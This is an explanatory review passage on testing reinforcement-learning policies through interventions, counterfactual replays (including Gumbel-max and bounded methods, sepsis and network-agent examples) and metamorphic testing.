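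To test for tunnelling, Foley and colleagues took each brick in turn, removed all the others in its column to leave a tunnel that needed one more hit, and measured how long the agent took to hit that brick. An agent that aims for tunnels should finish one quickly in any column, but the median time ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on the brick. The agent with more training was fast in the centre column, and the other favoured the right side of the screen. Both sent the ball to their usual places whatever the board looked like, and Foley and colleagues call the tunnel requirement "completely unsupported". Because they used a different training algorithm from the 2015 work, their results don't establish what the original agent had learned, but they do show that watching an agent make a tunnel is poor evidence that it aims for tunnels.

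A longer paper on the same software, also titled *TOYBOX* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019), shows why an analyst needs to know how the environment works before changing it. The researchers wanted to learn whether an Amidar agent avoids enemies. But the enemies in the game appear to follow a fixed list of positions, so if the analyst moves an enemy, it jumps to the next position on the list. The researchers therefore had to replace the movement rule. They tried random movement, chasing the player on sight, and the rule that players believe the game uses.

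Tosch and colleagues then started all the enemies close to the player and were surprised that the agent did well. They found that it was using up its jumps at the start of the game, when each jump let the player pass a nearby enemy. Without jumps, it died quickly under every rule except the fixed list on which it had trained. They conclude that their agents had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies and may have memorised the enemies' paths. The agent's success against nearby enemies would have supported the opposite conclusion if they had not also tested it without jumps.

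An intervention may fail to change an agent's behavior because of how the game is set up. In Space Invaders, the player can shelter from enemy fire under three shields. Removing two or all three of them did not change where the agent spent its time. But even random actions earned a fairly good score in this version of the game, so the agent may have had little reason to learn about shields.

### Testing explanations drawn from heat maps

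Researchers often explain an agent's play with a saliency map, a heat map over the screen that marks the regions that most influence the network's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, conclude that such maps can suggest explanations but can't establish them. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims based on saliency maps from 11 papers in a pool of 90. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment.

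A saliency map is itself made from many small interventions. One common method blurs a patch of the screen and measures how much the network's output changes. But the game would never draw the blurred picture, so the network's reaction to it may mean little. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox to change the state of the game, so that the game drew a consistent screen. They also warn against "fat-hand" interventions, a term from causal modelling for interventions that change other relevant things along with the intended one. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy.

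Their first test used the Breakout tunnel again. In one frame the map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent was aiming there. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks are shifted sideways. But it faded when they shifted the bricks left and grew stronger when they shifted them right, so the brightness depended on where the tunnel was.

Another test changed the score displayed on the Amidar screen, which the heat map often marked as strongly as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the displayed number, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes lowered the agent's actual reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died earlier, so its play depended on the displayed score even though players don't need it. The heat map looked almost the same under every change.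 Changes in the map had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.27 with changes in reward, so the researchers could not use the map to tell which alteration would harm the agent.

In the third test, the researchers thought that enemies became brighter on the map as they approached the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation between distance and brightness, which was enough to discredit this explanation before any intervention. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect.

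The first and third tests measure how the map changes, not what the agent does. They show that the map is a poor guide to tunnels and enemies, but an agent could still aim for a tunnel that the map doesn't mark. The test with nearly finished tunnels checks more directly whether the agent aims for them, because it measures where the ball goes.

### The problem of finding the hypothesis

In all these experiments, someone had to think of the right feature to change. Déletang and colleagues admit that the floor in their maze was easy to spot and that analysts can't expect this in general. If a policy relies on a feature nobody suspects, every planned test may come out as expected. This is the most serious objection to the method, because the results then depend as much on which features the analyst thought to change as on the policy.

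Testing every set of features that a policy might rely on quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets, which is over a million for 20 features. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) faced this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, where they trained policies to imitate an expert. In their example, a driving network's input includes the car's dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

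To solve this, they trained a single network that works with any subset of the features switched off. They then ran it with different subsets, recorded the reward, and used a simple regression to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the reward. They used these estimates to choose the next subset, so they did not have to try every one. When an expert was available, they instead asked what the expert would do in the states where the different versions of the network disagreed most.

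An analyst can't apply this search directly to a finished policy, because the policy may react unpredictably when features are removed from its input. The search also needs a list of separate features. But the analyst can still choose cases by disagreement, since the most informative scenarios are those where rival hypotheses predict different actions. Déletang and colleagues give a small example with a red agent and a blue agent that step left or right together. One leads and the other copies it, with occasional random moves. Watching them leaves the probability that the blue agent leads at 0.5, however often they step together. If the analyst forces the red agent left and the blue agent goes right, that probability rises to 0.82 after a single trial.

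### Learning an explanation from perturbed actions

The method of Kekić and colleagues, introduced earlier, instead explains the reward Y by a single cause Z, and the algorithm determines what Z consists of.

At each step the policy chooses an action Aₜ, and the simulator carries out Aₜ + δₜ, where δₜ is drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero. Unlike do(A = a), this shift leaves the action dependent on what the policy observes. The researchers made the shifts about as large as they could without seriously damaging performance. Larger shifts give a clearer signal, but the resulting behaviour reflects the policy less.

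The algorithm learns a function τ, which turns the full record of states and actions into a single number Z, and a function ω, which turns the pattern of shifts into a change in Z. The reward must be a linear function of Z plus noise. The algorithm adjusts τ and ω until the small model predicts roughly the same distribution of Z and Y as the simulator produces for each pattern of shifts.

τ is a sum of separate contributions, one for each variable at each moment, which keeps the result readable. An analyst can draw it as a heat map showing which values at which times are associated with high or low reward. Unlike a saliency map, this heat map must predict how the reward changes under the shifts, so the experiment can show that it is wrong.

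In the pendulum task, the researchers shifted the turning force during the first 75 of 200 steps and explained the reward over the remaining steps. They examined two policies, including the one with the unexpected preference for clockwise swings. For the other policy, ω indicated that more force in the negative direction would raise the reward, especially late in the shifted period. Recordings confirmed that this was because the policy often failed to steady the pendulum at the top, let it tip over on the positive side and then drove it through a whole extra turn. An earlier version of the method, restricted to linear functions, also found this fault but not the clockwise bias.

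The table-tennis task uses a simulated robot arm with four joints and air-driven artificial muscles. τ was high for runs in which the arm swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low for runs in which it swung forward too early. τ also indicated that balls were difficult if they flew towards the outside edge of the table or bounced close to the net. The researchers checked this against the positions of 400 missed balls, which passed above the racket more often than below it, and on the outside more often than on the inside.

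The finding about the swing has experimental support because the shifts changed the arm's movements. The shifts could not change the ball's flight before contact, so the finding about difficult balls comes from comparing different launches. The evidence for the clockwise bias likewise comes from comparing different starting positions rather than from perturbing actions. That comparison is fair because the starting positions were random.

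Kekić and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, there is only one exact summary of this kind, apart from its scale and starting point. The assumptions include noise that is added to each variable and tests that cover every possible shift. No real experiment meets the second condition. They suspect that, with a limited range of shifts, infinitely many summaries could satisfy their main measure of fit. They therefore add a penalty that favours a bell-shaped distribution for Z. The penalty helped on artificial data when the shifts were weak compared with the noise. The method recovered the correct summary on ten artificial systems with known answers.

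The method needs a lot of simulation. For each policy, the researchers used 100,000 patterns of shifts with 100 runs each, or 10 million runs in all, compared with 1,000 in Déletang and colleagues' mazes. The runs took about 150 processor-core hours for each pendulum policy and 3,400 for table tennis. Collecting this many runs is practical in a fast simulator but not on a physical robot. The experiments also used continuous actions and a few measured variables. Policies that choose among discrete actions would need a different kind of perturbation, and those that work from camera images would first need a way to turn the images into meaningful variables.

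A more basic limit is that the shifts leave the scene unchanged. If an analyst applied a version of the method to agent A in the ordinary maze, random shifts would sometimes push the agent into the wrong arm, and the summary would correctly link the reward to the arm it entered. The summary would not show that the agent had used the floor to choose an arm, because following the floor in ordinary mazes does not reduce the agent's reward. So although the method can find an unsuspected reason why a policy sometimes fails, it cannot find an unsuspected shortcut in a policy that keeps succeeding.

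### Automated experimenters in 2026

Déletang and colleagues wrote that they could not see how to automate inventing hypotheses. Several projects from 2026 automate parts of this process, though mostly to study things other than how policies behave in scenarios. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) presents HYVE, a language-model agent that studies the components of neural networks. HYVE observes a component, proposes a short claim about its role, and writes a test plan stating which result would refute the claim. It then writes and runs the code for the intervention. If the claim fails, HYVE adds it to a list of refuted ideas and proposes another.

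*ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) is closer to policy testing because its subjects are reinforcement learning agents. The agents perform bandit tasks, in which they choose repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs. The system designs a series of experiments suited to each agent and uses the results to build a readable model of its behaviour. However, a bandit task has very few features to vary, so success there doesn't show that the approach could find a misleading floor or a brake light in a scene with many features.

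*CausaLab* (2026) can be used to measure how often an automated experimenter reaches the right causal conclusion, which an analyst would want to know before relying on one. An AI agent receives initial measurements of imaginary crystals, changes one property at a time, observes the result and revises its hypothesis. At the end it must state which properties affect the crystal's frequency and give the equation that relates them. Examiners can then compare its answer with the hidden causal model that generated the data.

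*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an automated search for behaviours that language-model agents acquire while training on the strategy game Diplomacy. The researchers put ten of the hypotheses from this search into the instructions of a model that had not trained on the game, and its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65 (14.2%). They report a p-value of 0.006, but the evidence looks weaker than that, given the ten games in each condition and the reported spread of scores. The experiment also tests only whether the behaviours help a different model to win. To learn whether the trained agent relies on them, an analyst would have to change the situations that call for each behaviour and watch that agent's moves.

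Automation makes it easy to test many hypotheses, but more tests produce more false positives. If an automated analyst tests 100 features that have no influence on a policy, using a 5% significance threshold, about five should appear to have an effect. The analyst can guard against this by repeating each promising test on new rollouts that it didn't use to form the hypothesis.

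## Replaying a recorded case with something changed

Experiments over many runs show how a policy tends to behave, but after an accident or a death, people want to know about one case. They may ask whether a patient would have lived if the learned policy had chosen the treatment. An analyst can try to answer by replaying the recorded case, as in the brake-light example. The analyst infers the noise terms from the record, then changes an action, a feature of the scene or the whole policy and runs the model forward with the same noise. Often the analyst can't infer the noise exactly, only how probable each possible value is.

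A fresh simulation from the same starting point draws new noise instead of inferring it from the record, so it doesn't use the recorded information about how this case turned out.

A replay and a fresh simulation can give very different results. In a hypothetical trial, 70% of patients survive with a drug and 50% without it. One patient took the drug and survived. A fresh simulation without the drug gives her a 50% chance of survival, like anyone else. But her survival is evidence that her circumstances were better than average. Suppose each patient has a noise term U, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and survives if U is at most 0.7 with the drug or at most 0.5 without it. She survived with the drug, so her U was at most 0.7, and a replay without the drug gives her a survival chance of 0.5/0.7, or about 71%.

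This calculation assumes that the drug never kills anyone who would have survived without it. Pearl calls this monotonicity, and Oberst and Sontag note that epidemiologists rely on it. The trial cannot confirm it, because no patient is in both groups. Without this assumption, the trial shows only that at least 20% of patients would survive with or without the drug (0.7 + 0.5 − 1), so the patient's chance could be anywhere from 29% (0.2/0.7) to 71%.

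Replaying also separates the effect of an action from luck. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, give the example of a planet whose three suns move so chaotically that deadly heat or cold can arrive without warning. Someone who took shelter a day late and barely survived might wonder whether sheltering earlier would have helped. If they imagine new weather, the outcome may differ because they sheltered earlier or because the suns moved differently. Keeping the weather that actually occurred ensures that any difference in the outcome comes from the decision.

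Kim and colleagues use such replays to train agents. They show that when several causal models fit the same environment, choosing one arbitrarily doesn't bias the training, because training only needs estimates that are right on average. But an arbitrary choice can give an analyst the wrong answer about a particular case.

### Two models that fit all the data

Oberst and Sontag illustrate the problem with an example that has four possible outcomes. Action a leads to outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. For another action, a′, the probabilities are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. In the recorded case, someone took action a and outcome 2 followed. The question is what would have happened in that case under a′.

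To answer, the modeller needs a mechanism that turns noise into outcomes. A simple one draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and divides that range into one interval per outcome, each as long as that outcome's probability. The modeller still has to choose the order of the intervals. Model A uses the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and model B uses 1, 2, 4, 3.

| Outcome | Model A, action a | Model A, action a′ | Model B, action a | Model B, action a′ |
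|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.25 | none | 0 to 0.25 | none |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

In both models, outcome 2 under action a means that U was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under a′, every value of U in that interval leads to outcome 3 in model A and outcome 4 in model B, so the two models assign probability 1 to different outcomes.

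Both models give each outcome the same probability after each action, so even a randomised trial with unlimited patients couldn't distinguish them. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to take both actions in the same case, with the same chance factors.

A simulator can have the same ambiguity without anyone noticing. Programs often pick a random outcome by drawing one number and working down a list, just as models A and B do. If an analyst replays a run with the same seed and a different action, the result may depend on the order in which a programmer listed the outcomes. This doesn't matter for a question about the simulated run itself, as in the mazes of Déletang and colleagues, because the program defines what would have happened there. But when a simulator represents a hospital, the order of the list provides no information about real patients.

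Reusing the seed may also fail to reproduce the noise. If the changed action makes the program draw one extra random number, every later draw shifts by one place, so the rest of the run has different noise. Programmers can prevent this by giving each source of randomness its own stream of random numbers.

### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max model

Model A's answer is odd. Changing from a to a′ leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged and makes outcome 3 less likely, yet the model moves this case from outcome 2 to outcome 3. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition that excludes such answers, which they call counterfactual stability. Write pᵢ for the probability of outcome i under the action taken and pᵢ′ for its probability under the alternative. If outcome i occurred, a replay may give a different outcome j only if

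pⱼ′ / pⱼ > pᵢ′ / pᵢ

The change of action must have favoured j more than i. The ratios for the four outcomes are 0, 1, 0.83 and 2.5. Since outcome 2 occurred, only outcome 4, which has a higher ratio, can replace it.

When there are only two outcomes and two treatments, stability implies monotonicity, which was enough to settle the drug example. Stability isn't enough here, because Model B satisfies it and gives outcome 4 with certainty, while other stable models keep outcome 2 with certainty.

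Oberst and Sontag therefore choose the Gumbel-max model. Each outcome j receives a score, log pⱼ + gⱼ, where pⱼ is its probability and gⱼ is a noise term, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. The noise term equals −log(−log uⱼ), where uⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each outcome. This rule reproduces any set of probabilities. In a replay, the noise terms stay the same and only the probabilities change, so another outcome can replace the recorded one only if the change multiplies its probability by a larger factor than the recorded outcome's.

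In practice, a computer draws many sets of noise terms that agree with the record and counts the resulting outcomes, but the four-outcome example can be solved exactly. The outcome with the highest score is the one with the smallest value of Eⱼ/pⱼ, where Eⱼ = −log uⱼ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1.

- Under action a, outcome 2 won at some time t. The winning time also has an exponential distribution with mean 1, whichever outcome wins.
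- Outcome 4 would have finished later, at t + x. Exponential waiting times have no memory, so the extra time x is exponential too, with rate 0.2.
- Under a′, outcome 2 still finishes at t. Outcome 4's time shrinks by a factor of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, to 0.4(t + x). Outcome 3 takes longer than before and outcome 1 never finishes.
- Outcome 4 wins if 0.4(t + x) < t, which means x < 1.5t. For a given t, the probability of this is 1 − e^(−0.3t).
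- Averaged over t, the probability is 1 − 1/1.3 = 3/13.

The replay therefore gives outcome 2 with probability 10/13 and outcome 4 with probability 3/13.

| Method | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh simulation under a′ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Replay, model A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Replay, model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Replay, Gumbel-max | 0 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 |

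No data favour the Gumbel-max row over the two above it. The case for the mechanism rests partly on its intuitive answers and partly on convenience, since a modeller can add it to any existing model that gives probabilities for discrete states. Oberst and Sontag knew of no other mechanism that satisfies stability and can reproduce every set of probabilities, but they had no proof that none exists. They suggested studying how much the replays depend on the choice of mechanism.

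### A policy that stopped treatment too early

Oberst and Sontag tried replays on a simulated sepsis ward that they designed to produce a bad policy. Each patient has four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. At each step, a policy can give antibiotics, vasopressors or mechanical ventilation, in any combination. Patients go home when all four signs are normal and all treatment has stopped, and the policy receives a reward of +1. They die if three or more signs are abnormal at once, and the reward is −1. The reward is 0 for a patient still on the ward after 20 steps.

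A nearly ideal policy, computed with full knowledge of the simulator, stood in for the clinicians and treated 1,000 patients. It took a random alternative action 5% of the time. The researchers then deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, estimated the transition probabilities from counts in the remaining data, and computed the policy that earned the most reward in this fitted model.

The researchers repeated the experiment 100 times. On average, the policy standing in for the clinicians earned 0.31. The fitted model predicted 0.81 for the learned policy, and a standard off-policy evaluation on the same records estimated 0.61. When the researchers ran the learned policy in the real simulator, it earned −0.27.

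To find out why the model's predictions were so optimistic, Oberst and Sontag used the Gumbel-max mechanism to replay each of the 1,000 patients from their main experiment five times under the learned policy. They grouped the patients by their recorded outcome and their most common outcome in the replays. About 10% had died in the record but went home in most replays, and a doctor would want to read these patients' charts first.

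The replays of one patient show the fault. Each replay follows the record until the learned policy chooses a different action. The policy then stops treatment, and all five replays end with the patient going home. But the patient's full record shows dangerously low glucose at several of the points where the policy stopped treatment. The fitted model had no glucose variable. Most patients in its data whose other three signs were normal went home once treatment stopped, so it predicted the same for this patient.

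The replays' reward estimates were as optimistic as those of the model that produced them. Oberst and Sontag prove that the average reward over all replays must equal the model's ordinary estimate if the recorded cases follow the model. This holds for every mechanism that fits the model's probabilities, so replacing Gumbel-max with another such mechanism could change which patients survive in the replays but would not lower the average.

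Replays are useful because they break that average into claims about particular patients. A doctor can use a patient's chart to check the claim that the patient would have gone home if treatment had stopped, but nobody can check a predicted reward of 0.81 that way. The glucose readings that exposed the error came from outside the model, and without them the replay's result would have looked good.

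The researchers also computed the policy from the same model they then used to test it. Such a test is likely to overestimate how well the policy performs, because the computation chooses the actions with the highest estimated value, including those whose value the model overestimates. Missing variables caused only part of the error. When the model included every variable, it still predicted 0.58 for a policy that actually earned −0.19. That model had 1,440 states to estimate from 1,000 patients, compared with 144 states when glucose and diabetes were missing. An analyst could reduce the errors that come from small samples by testing the policy with a model fitted to different patients. If those records also lacked glucose, however, the second model would be wrong in the same way as the first.

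The researchers planted the fault, so they knew what to look for, and no clinicians took part. The study shows that replays can direct a reviewer to such a fault, but not how often reviewers would recognise it. In his thesis, Oberst also applied the procedure to real healthcare data and a published sepsis policy, where there is no simulator to check the results against.

### When the agent is the unknown

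In the sepsis replays, the analyst knew the policy and had to infer the chance factors that affected the patient. Déletang and colleagues consider an analyst who understands the environment but has only one recorded run of an unfamiliar agent. In their example, two identical rooms each contain a red pill and a green pill, and a gate to one of the rooms opens at random. The agent goes through the open gate and takes the red pill. The analyst wants to know whether it would also have taken the red pill if the other gate had opened.

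An analyst with access to the agent could reset the run and open the other gate. Without access, the analyst needs some idea of what kinds of agent exist. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, measured how each behaved, and assumed that the unfamiliar agent was equally likely to be either kind. After the agent takes one red pill, the probability that it seeks red pills rises from 0.5 to 0.996. The probability that it would have taken the red pill in the other room is then 0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.992.

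The figure is high because the reference population is so simple. Suppose the analyst added a third kind of agent, which takes the red pill in this room and the green one in the other, and considered all three kinds equally likely. The single observation would fit this agent and the red-seeking one equally well, and the answer would fall to about 0.5. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst can't make meaningful counterfactual claims about a particular agent without a suitable reference class of agents, and that nobody can verify such claims by experiment.

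This seriously limits the testing of new systems. Two agents with the same design may have learned to follow different features, as in the grass and sand maze, where one followed the floor and the other the pill. An analyst can therefore rarely be sure that the reference population includes the kind of agent being tested. If the policy is available to run, running it is better than inferring its type.

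### Bounds instead of a single answer

Instead of choosing one mechanism, an analyst can also work out how much the answer could vary between mechanisms. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) does this for Markov decision processes, models in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action.

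Each noise value determines where every action would lead from every state, so it amounts to a complete table of destinations. A causal model assigns a probability to each table. In principle, a computer can find the highest and lowest possible answers to the counterfactual query by searching over all the assignments that fit the known transition probabilities. But a process with only 10 states and two actions has 10²⁰ tables, which makes the search impractical. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, replaces the search with formulas that give the two limits directly.

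Without further assumptions, the limits are often too wide to be useful. In the four-outcome example, the probability of outcome 2 in the replay could be anything from 0 to 1. Lally and colleagues therefore assume counterfactual stability and a condition they call counterfactual monotonicity. It has two parts:

- The outcome that occurred can't be less likely in the replay than in a fresh simulation of the alternative.
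- An outcome that was possible under the original action but did not occur can't be more likely in the replay than in a fresh simulation.

In the example, stability excludes outcomes 1 and 3. Monotonicity caps the probability of outcome 4 at 0.5, its value in a fresh simulation, so the probability of outcome 2 is between 0.5 and 1. The Gumbel-max answer of 10/13 is within this range.

Models A and B are both outside it. Model A violates stability, and model B violates monotonicity by raising the probability of outcome 4 from 0.5 to 1. So the formulas address the difficulty in Oberst and Sontag's example partly by ruling out the two models that created it. The bounds cover all compatible models that meet the two conditions, but data cannot show whether the real process meets them. Without the conditions, the range is 0 to 1, but someone who finds them plausible gets a range that is much safer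 to use than a single Gumbel-max figure.

The 2026 paper also accounts for a second source of uncertainty: the transition probabilities are estimated from a limited number of runs. Lally and colleagues put a confidence interval around each probability and extend the formulas to cover every process within the intervals. If the intervals contain the true process with 90% confidence, the counterfactual bounds hold with at least that confidence, given the two conditions.

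The method was checked in a grid world by replaying 100 runs of a poor policy under the best policy, whose true expected reward was 333. If the method is correct, this value should lie between the average lower and upper bounds.

| Source of the transition probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 runs | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 runs | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 runs | 241 | 389 |
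| Known exactly | 249 | 387 |

More data narrows the range, but a gap of 138 remains even when the probabilities are known exactly. Most of this gap must come from not knowing the mechanism, or from the method's conservative bounds. The method bounds each step separately, so it can combine extreme values that no single causal model would produce together.

Lally and colleagues also use the bounds to identify which actions were responsible for a failure. They look for the fewest changes to the recorded actions that would have raised the expected reward above a chosen threshold, even in the worst case within the bounds. In one grid-world run, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action avoided the fire in most replays, but none of them reached the goal. With two changes, over 60% reached it. The number of actions counted as mistakes therefore depends on the threshold the analyst chooses.

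Calculations based on Gumbel-max often suggested that fewer changes would be enough. The researchers compared the two approaches by the worst result their plans could produce under any mechanism within the bounds. In Frozen Lake, a standard navigation task, plans based on the bounds scored 34.6 on average, against a best possible 34.7, while plans based on Gumbel-max scored −4.8. The pattern was the same in two versions of the grid world and in an aircraft task. This comparison favours the bounds, because only that method was designed to guard against the worst mechanism, but it does show that a plan can depend heavily on an untestable assumption. The bounds were also faster to compute, taking 10 seconds for the aircraft task compared with 293 for Gumbel-max.

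The method would not have caught the missing glucose readings. Its intervals allow for small samples and unknown mechanisms, but the method assumes that the recorded state contains everything that matters. Lally and colleagues leave hidden confounders, continuous states and partially observed states to future work. With glucose missing, the bounds could exclude the patient's true outcome with high confidence.

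### Replaying a language-model agent

A language-model agent writes its actions one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampling program picks one at random. If this program uses the Gumbel-max rule and stores its random numbers, an analyst can reuse them exactly. The analyst doesn't have to assume anything about this part of the system, because Gumbel-max is how the software actually works.

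The agent's environment still has unrecorded noise. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) combines the two kinds of noise in an agent that manages a mobile network. An operator writes a request, the agent turns it into settings for a 5G base station, the network returns measurements of speed and delay, and the agent writes a report. The operator then asks what the agent would have reported if the request had been different.

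In the replay, the agent receives the new request and the stored token noise, and produces new settings. A neural network trained on many simulator runs infers the probable network conditions from the original measurements. The simulator then predicts how the new settings would have performed in those conditions, and the agent writes its report from that prediction, again with the stored noise.

The "real" network in the experiments was a detailed simulation, so Farzaneh and colleagues could get the true answer by rerunning it with the same seed. The replays used a simulator with simpler models of radio signals and traffic. They compared the replays with fresh runs of both simulators in 100 test cases.

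| Method | Error in speed | Error in delay | Report closest to the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay in the simplified simulator | 0.15 | 0.35 | 92% |
| Fresh run on the "real" network | 0.28 | 0.52 | 8% |
| Fresh run in the simplified simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0% |

Another language model, GPT-4, judged which report was closest. The replays did better than fresh runs on the "real" network even though they used a less accurate simulator. A fresh run has the right physics but different random conditions, and in these cases the conditions mattered more. The replays became more accurate as the researchers made the simulator's radio model more realistic, though the gains were smaller at higher levels of realism. Some error remained even when the simulator matched the network, because the inferred conditions were only approximately right.

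These experiments changed settings such as the number of users or the length of the run, which the agent was supposed to respond to. To test for a fault, an analyst could instead reword a request without changing its meaning. If the agent then chooses different settings with the same token noise, the new wording must have changed its probabilities. The change may be tiny, since a small shift can reverse a close choice between two tokens. To measure its size, the analyst would have to repeat the comparison with many draws of the noise, which makes the question interventional again.

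Because a single inferred set of network conditions may be wrong, Farzaneh and colleagues also developed a procedure that produces several replayed reports for each question. It discards reports that are unlikely or too similar to earlier ones, and stops once it has one that scores well enough. The researchers set the thresholds using 150 cases with known answers, so that the collection contains at least one acceptable report with a probability the user chooses. The operator can take a large and varied collection as a sign that the answer is uncertain.

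The guarantee depends on those known answers, which came from rerunning the "real" network with the same randomness. The operator of a physical network couldn't obtain them, because customers would not move and use their phones in exactly the same way again. The operator could set the thresholds in a simulator, but the guarantee would then apply to the simulator and might not hold for the physical network.

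## Stating what experts expect and judging a mismatch

Rollouts and replays show what a policy does, but an analyst needs a standard to judge it. Doctors often state their expectations loosely, for example "go easy on the vasopressors", so people can disagree about whether the policy complied. An expectation therefore has to be precise enough for a program to check.

### Four forms of expectation

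Suppose a policy sets the dose of a vasopressor, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The table gives one example of each form of expectation. The numbers are invented and are not medical guidance.

| Form | What the clinicians expect | Condition that a program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | No vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure | Under do(mean pressure = 110 mmHg), the dose is above zero in none of 3,000 scenarios |
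| Permitted range | A moderate dose when pressure is low | Under do(mean pressure = 55 mmHg), the dose is between 0.05 and 0.30 in at least 95% of 1,000 scenarios |
| No change | The bed number makes no difference | Changing only the bed number moves the dose by more than 0.01 in at most 1% of 1,000 pairs |
| Change in a stated direction | Lower pressure never leads to a lower dose, other things being equal | Lowering the mean pressure from 65 to 55 mmHg reduces the dose by more than 0.01 in at most 1% of 1,000 pairs |

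The limit of 0.01 keeps the program from reporting differences too small to matter to a patient. The percentages are the mismatch rates the clinicians will accept, but a sample can exceed them by chance. If the bed number really changes the dose in 1% of cases, 1,000 pairs will contain 10 mismatches on average, and the chance of 16 or more is below 5%. The analyst might therefore fail the policy only if there are at least 16 mismatches.

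A policy can pass the test for a forbidden action and still sometimes take that action. If it does so in one of every 1,000 scenarios on average, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a mismatch (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Finding no mismatch in 3,000 scenarios therefore rules out rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence, and only for the kinds of scenario the generator produces.

The last row of the table also depends on an unstated condition. If the pressure fell because the patient is bleeding, clinicians may want fluids first and less of the vasopressor. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a paper on automatic software testing, warns that a plausible rule can be invalid for inputs that violate an unstated precondition. The experts therefore have to work out where each rule applies as well as write it.

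### Judging a policy when nobody knows the right action

Writing a permitted range requires knowing which doses are acceptable. The conditions about bed numbers and falling pressure compare the policy's behaviour in two related scenarios, so they don't require this knowledge. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and use it when they don't know a program's correct output but do know how two outputs should be related. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes factorials. If it returns r for n, it should return r × (n + 1) for n + 1, and a tester can check this without knowing either factorial.

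*Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing reinforcement learning policies, defines such a relation for a program P: for all inputs x and y, if rᵢ(x, y) holds, then rₒ(P(x), P(y)) must hold. Here rᵢ relates the inputs and rₒ relates the outputs. A correct policy must satisfy the relation, but a bad policy can also satisfy it. For example, a policy that gives every patient the same dose would pass both comparison tests in the table.

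The approach can also show that a failure was avoidable. A crash doesn't prove that a policy drove badly, since traffic can make a crash unavoidable. Finding out whether it was avoidable normally requires knowing the best possible policy. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) instead compares the scenario with a harder one. Suppose a policy crashes on a road with five other cars but gets through when the analyst adds a sixth. The driving that worked with six cars would also have worked with five, so the crash was avoidable.

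The proof takes one line. Let s be the harder state and t the easier one. Write P(π, s) for the probability that policy π fails from s, and P*(s) for the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve there. Because t is easier, P*(t) ≤ P*(s). If the policy fails more often from t than from s, then

P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P*(s) ≥ P*(t)

so it fails from t more often than it has to.

Eniser and colleagues handled chance in two ways. In the first, they gave both runs the same random seed, so a single run of each was enough. However, a decision that causes a crash in one particular stream of traffic may be the right one in most others. In the second, they estimated each failure probability from 50 runs, which takes much longer.

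They tested policies for three games: driving on a two-lane highway, landing a spacecraft on uneven ground, and walking a two-legged robot over rough terrain. They made the scenarios easier or harder by removing or adding a car, lowering or raising the ground, and smoothing or roughening the terrain. The changes had to be small, because a good policy rarely fails in a much easier scenario and a bad one rarely succeeds in a much harder one. The highway game was simple enough to check exactly which states the policy handled worse than necessary, and this check found 588.7 such states on average, while the comparison method found 553.2. In the landing game, at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, so a tester who counted every failure as a fault would have reported at least twice the true number of faults.

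The highway result probably needs some caution. The method tries up to 500 harder versions of a state and reports a fault as soon as one of them has a lower estimated failure rate than the original. Each estimate comes from only 50 runs, so some will be lower by luck. The two totals are close, but the two checks may still have picked different states. Eniser and colleagues leave proper confidence bounds to future work.

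The comparison also relies on the causal assumption that an extra car doesn't affect the other cars. This holds in the highway game, where other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes. On a real road, an extra car might make the cars behind it brake and open a gap for the policy, so the road with six cars could be the easier one.

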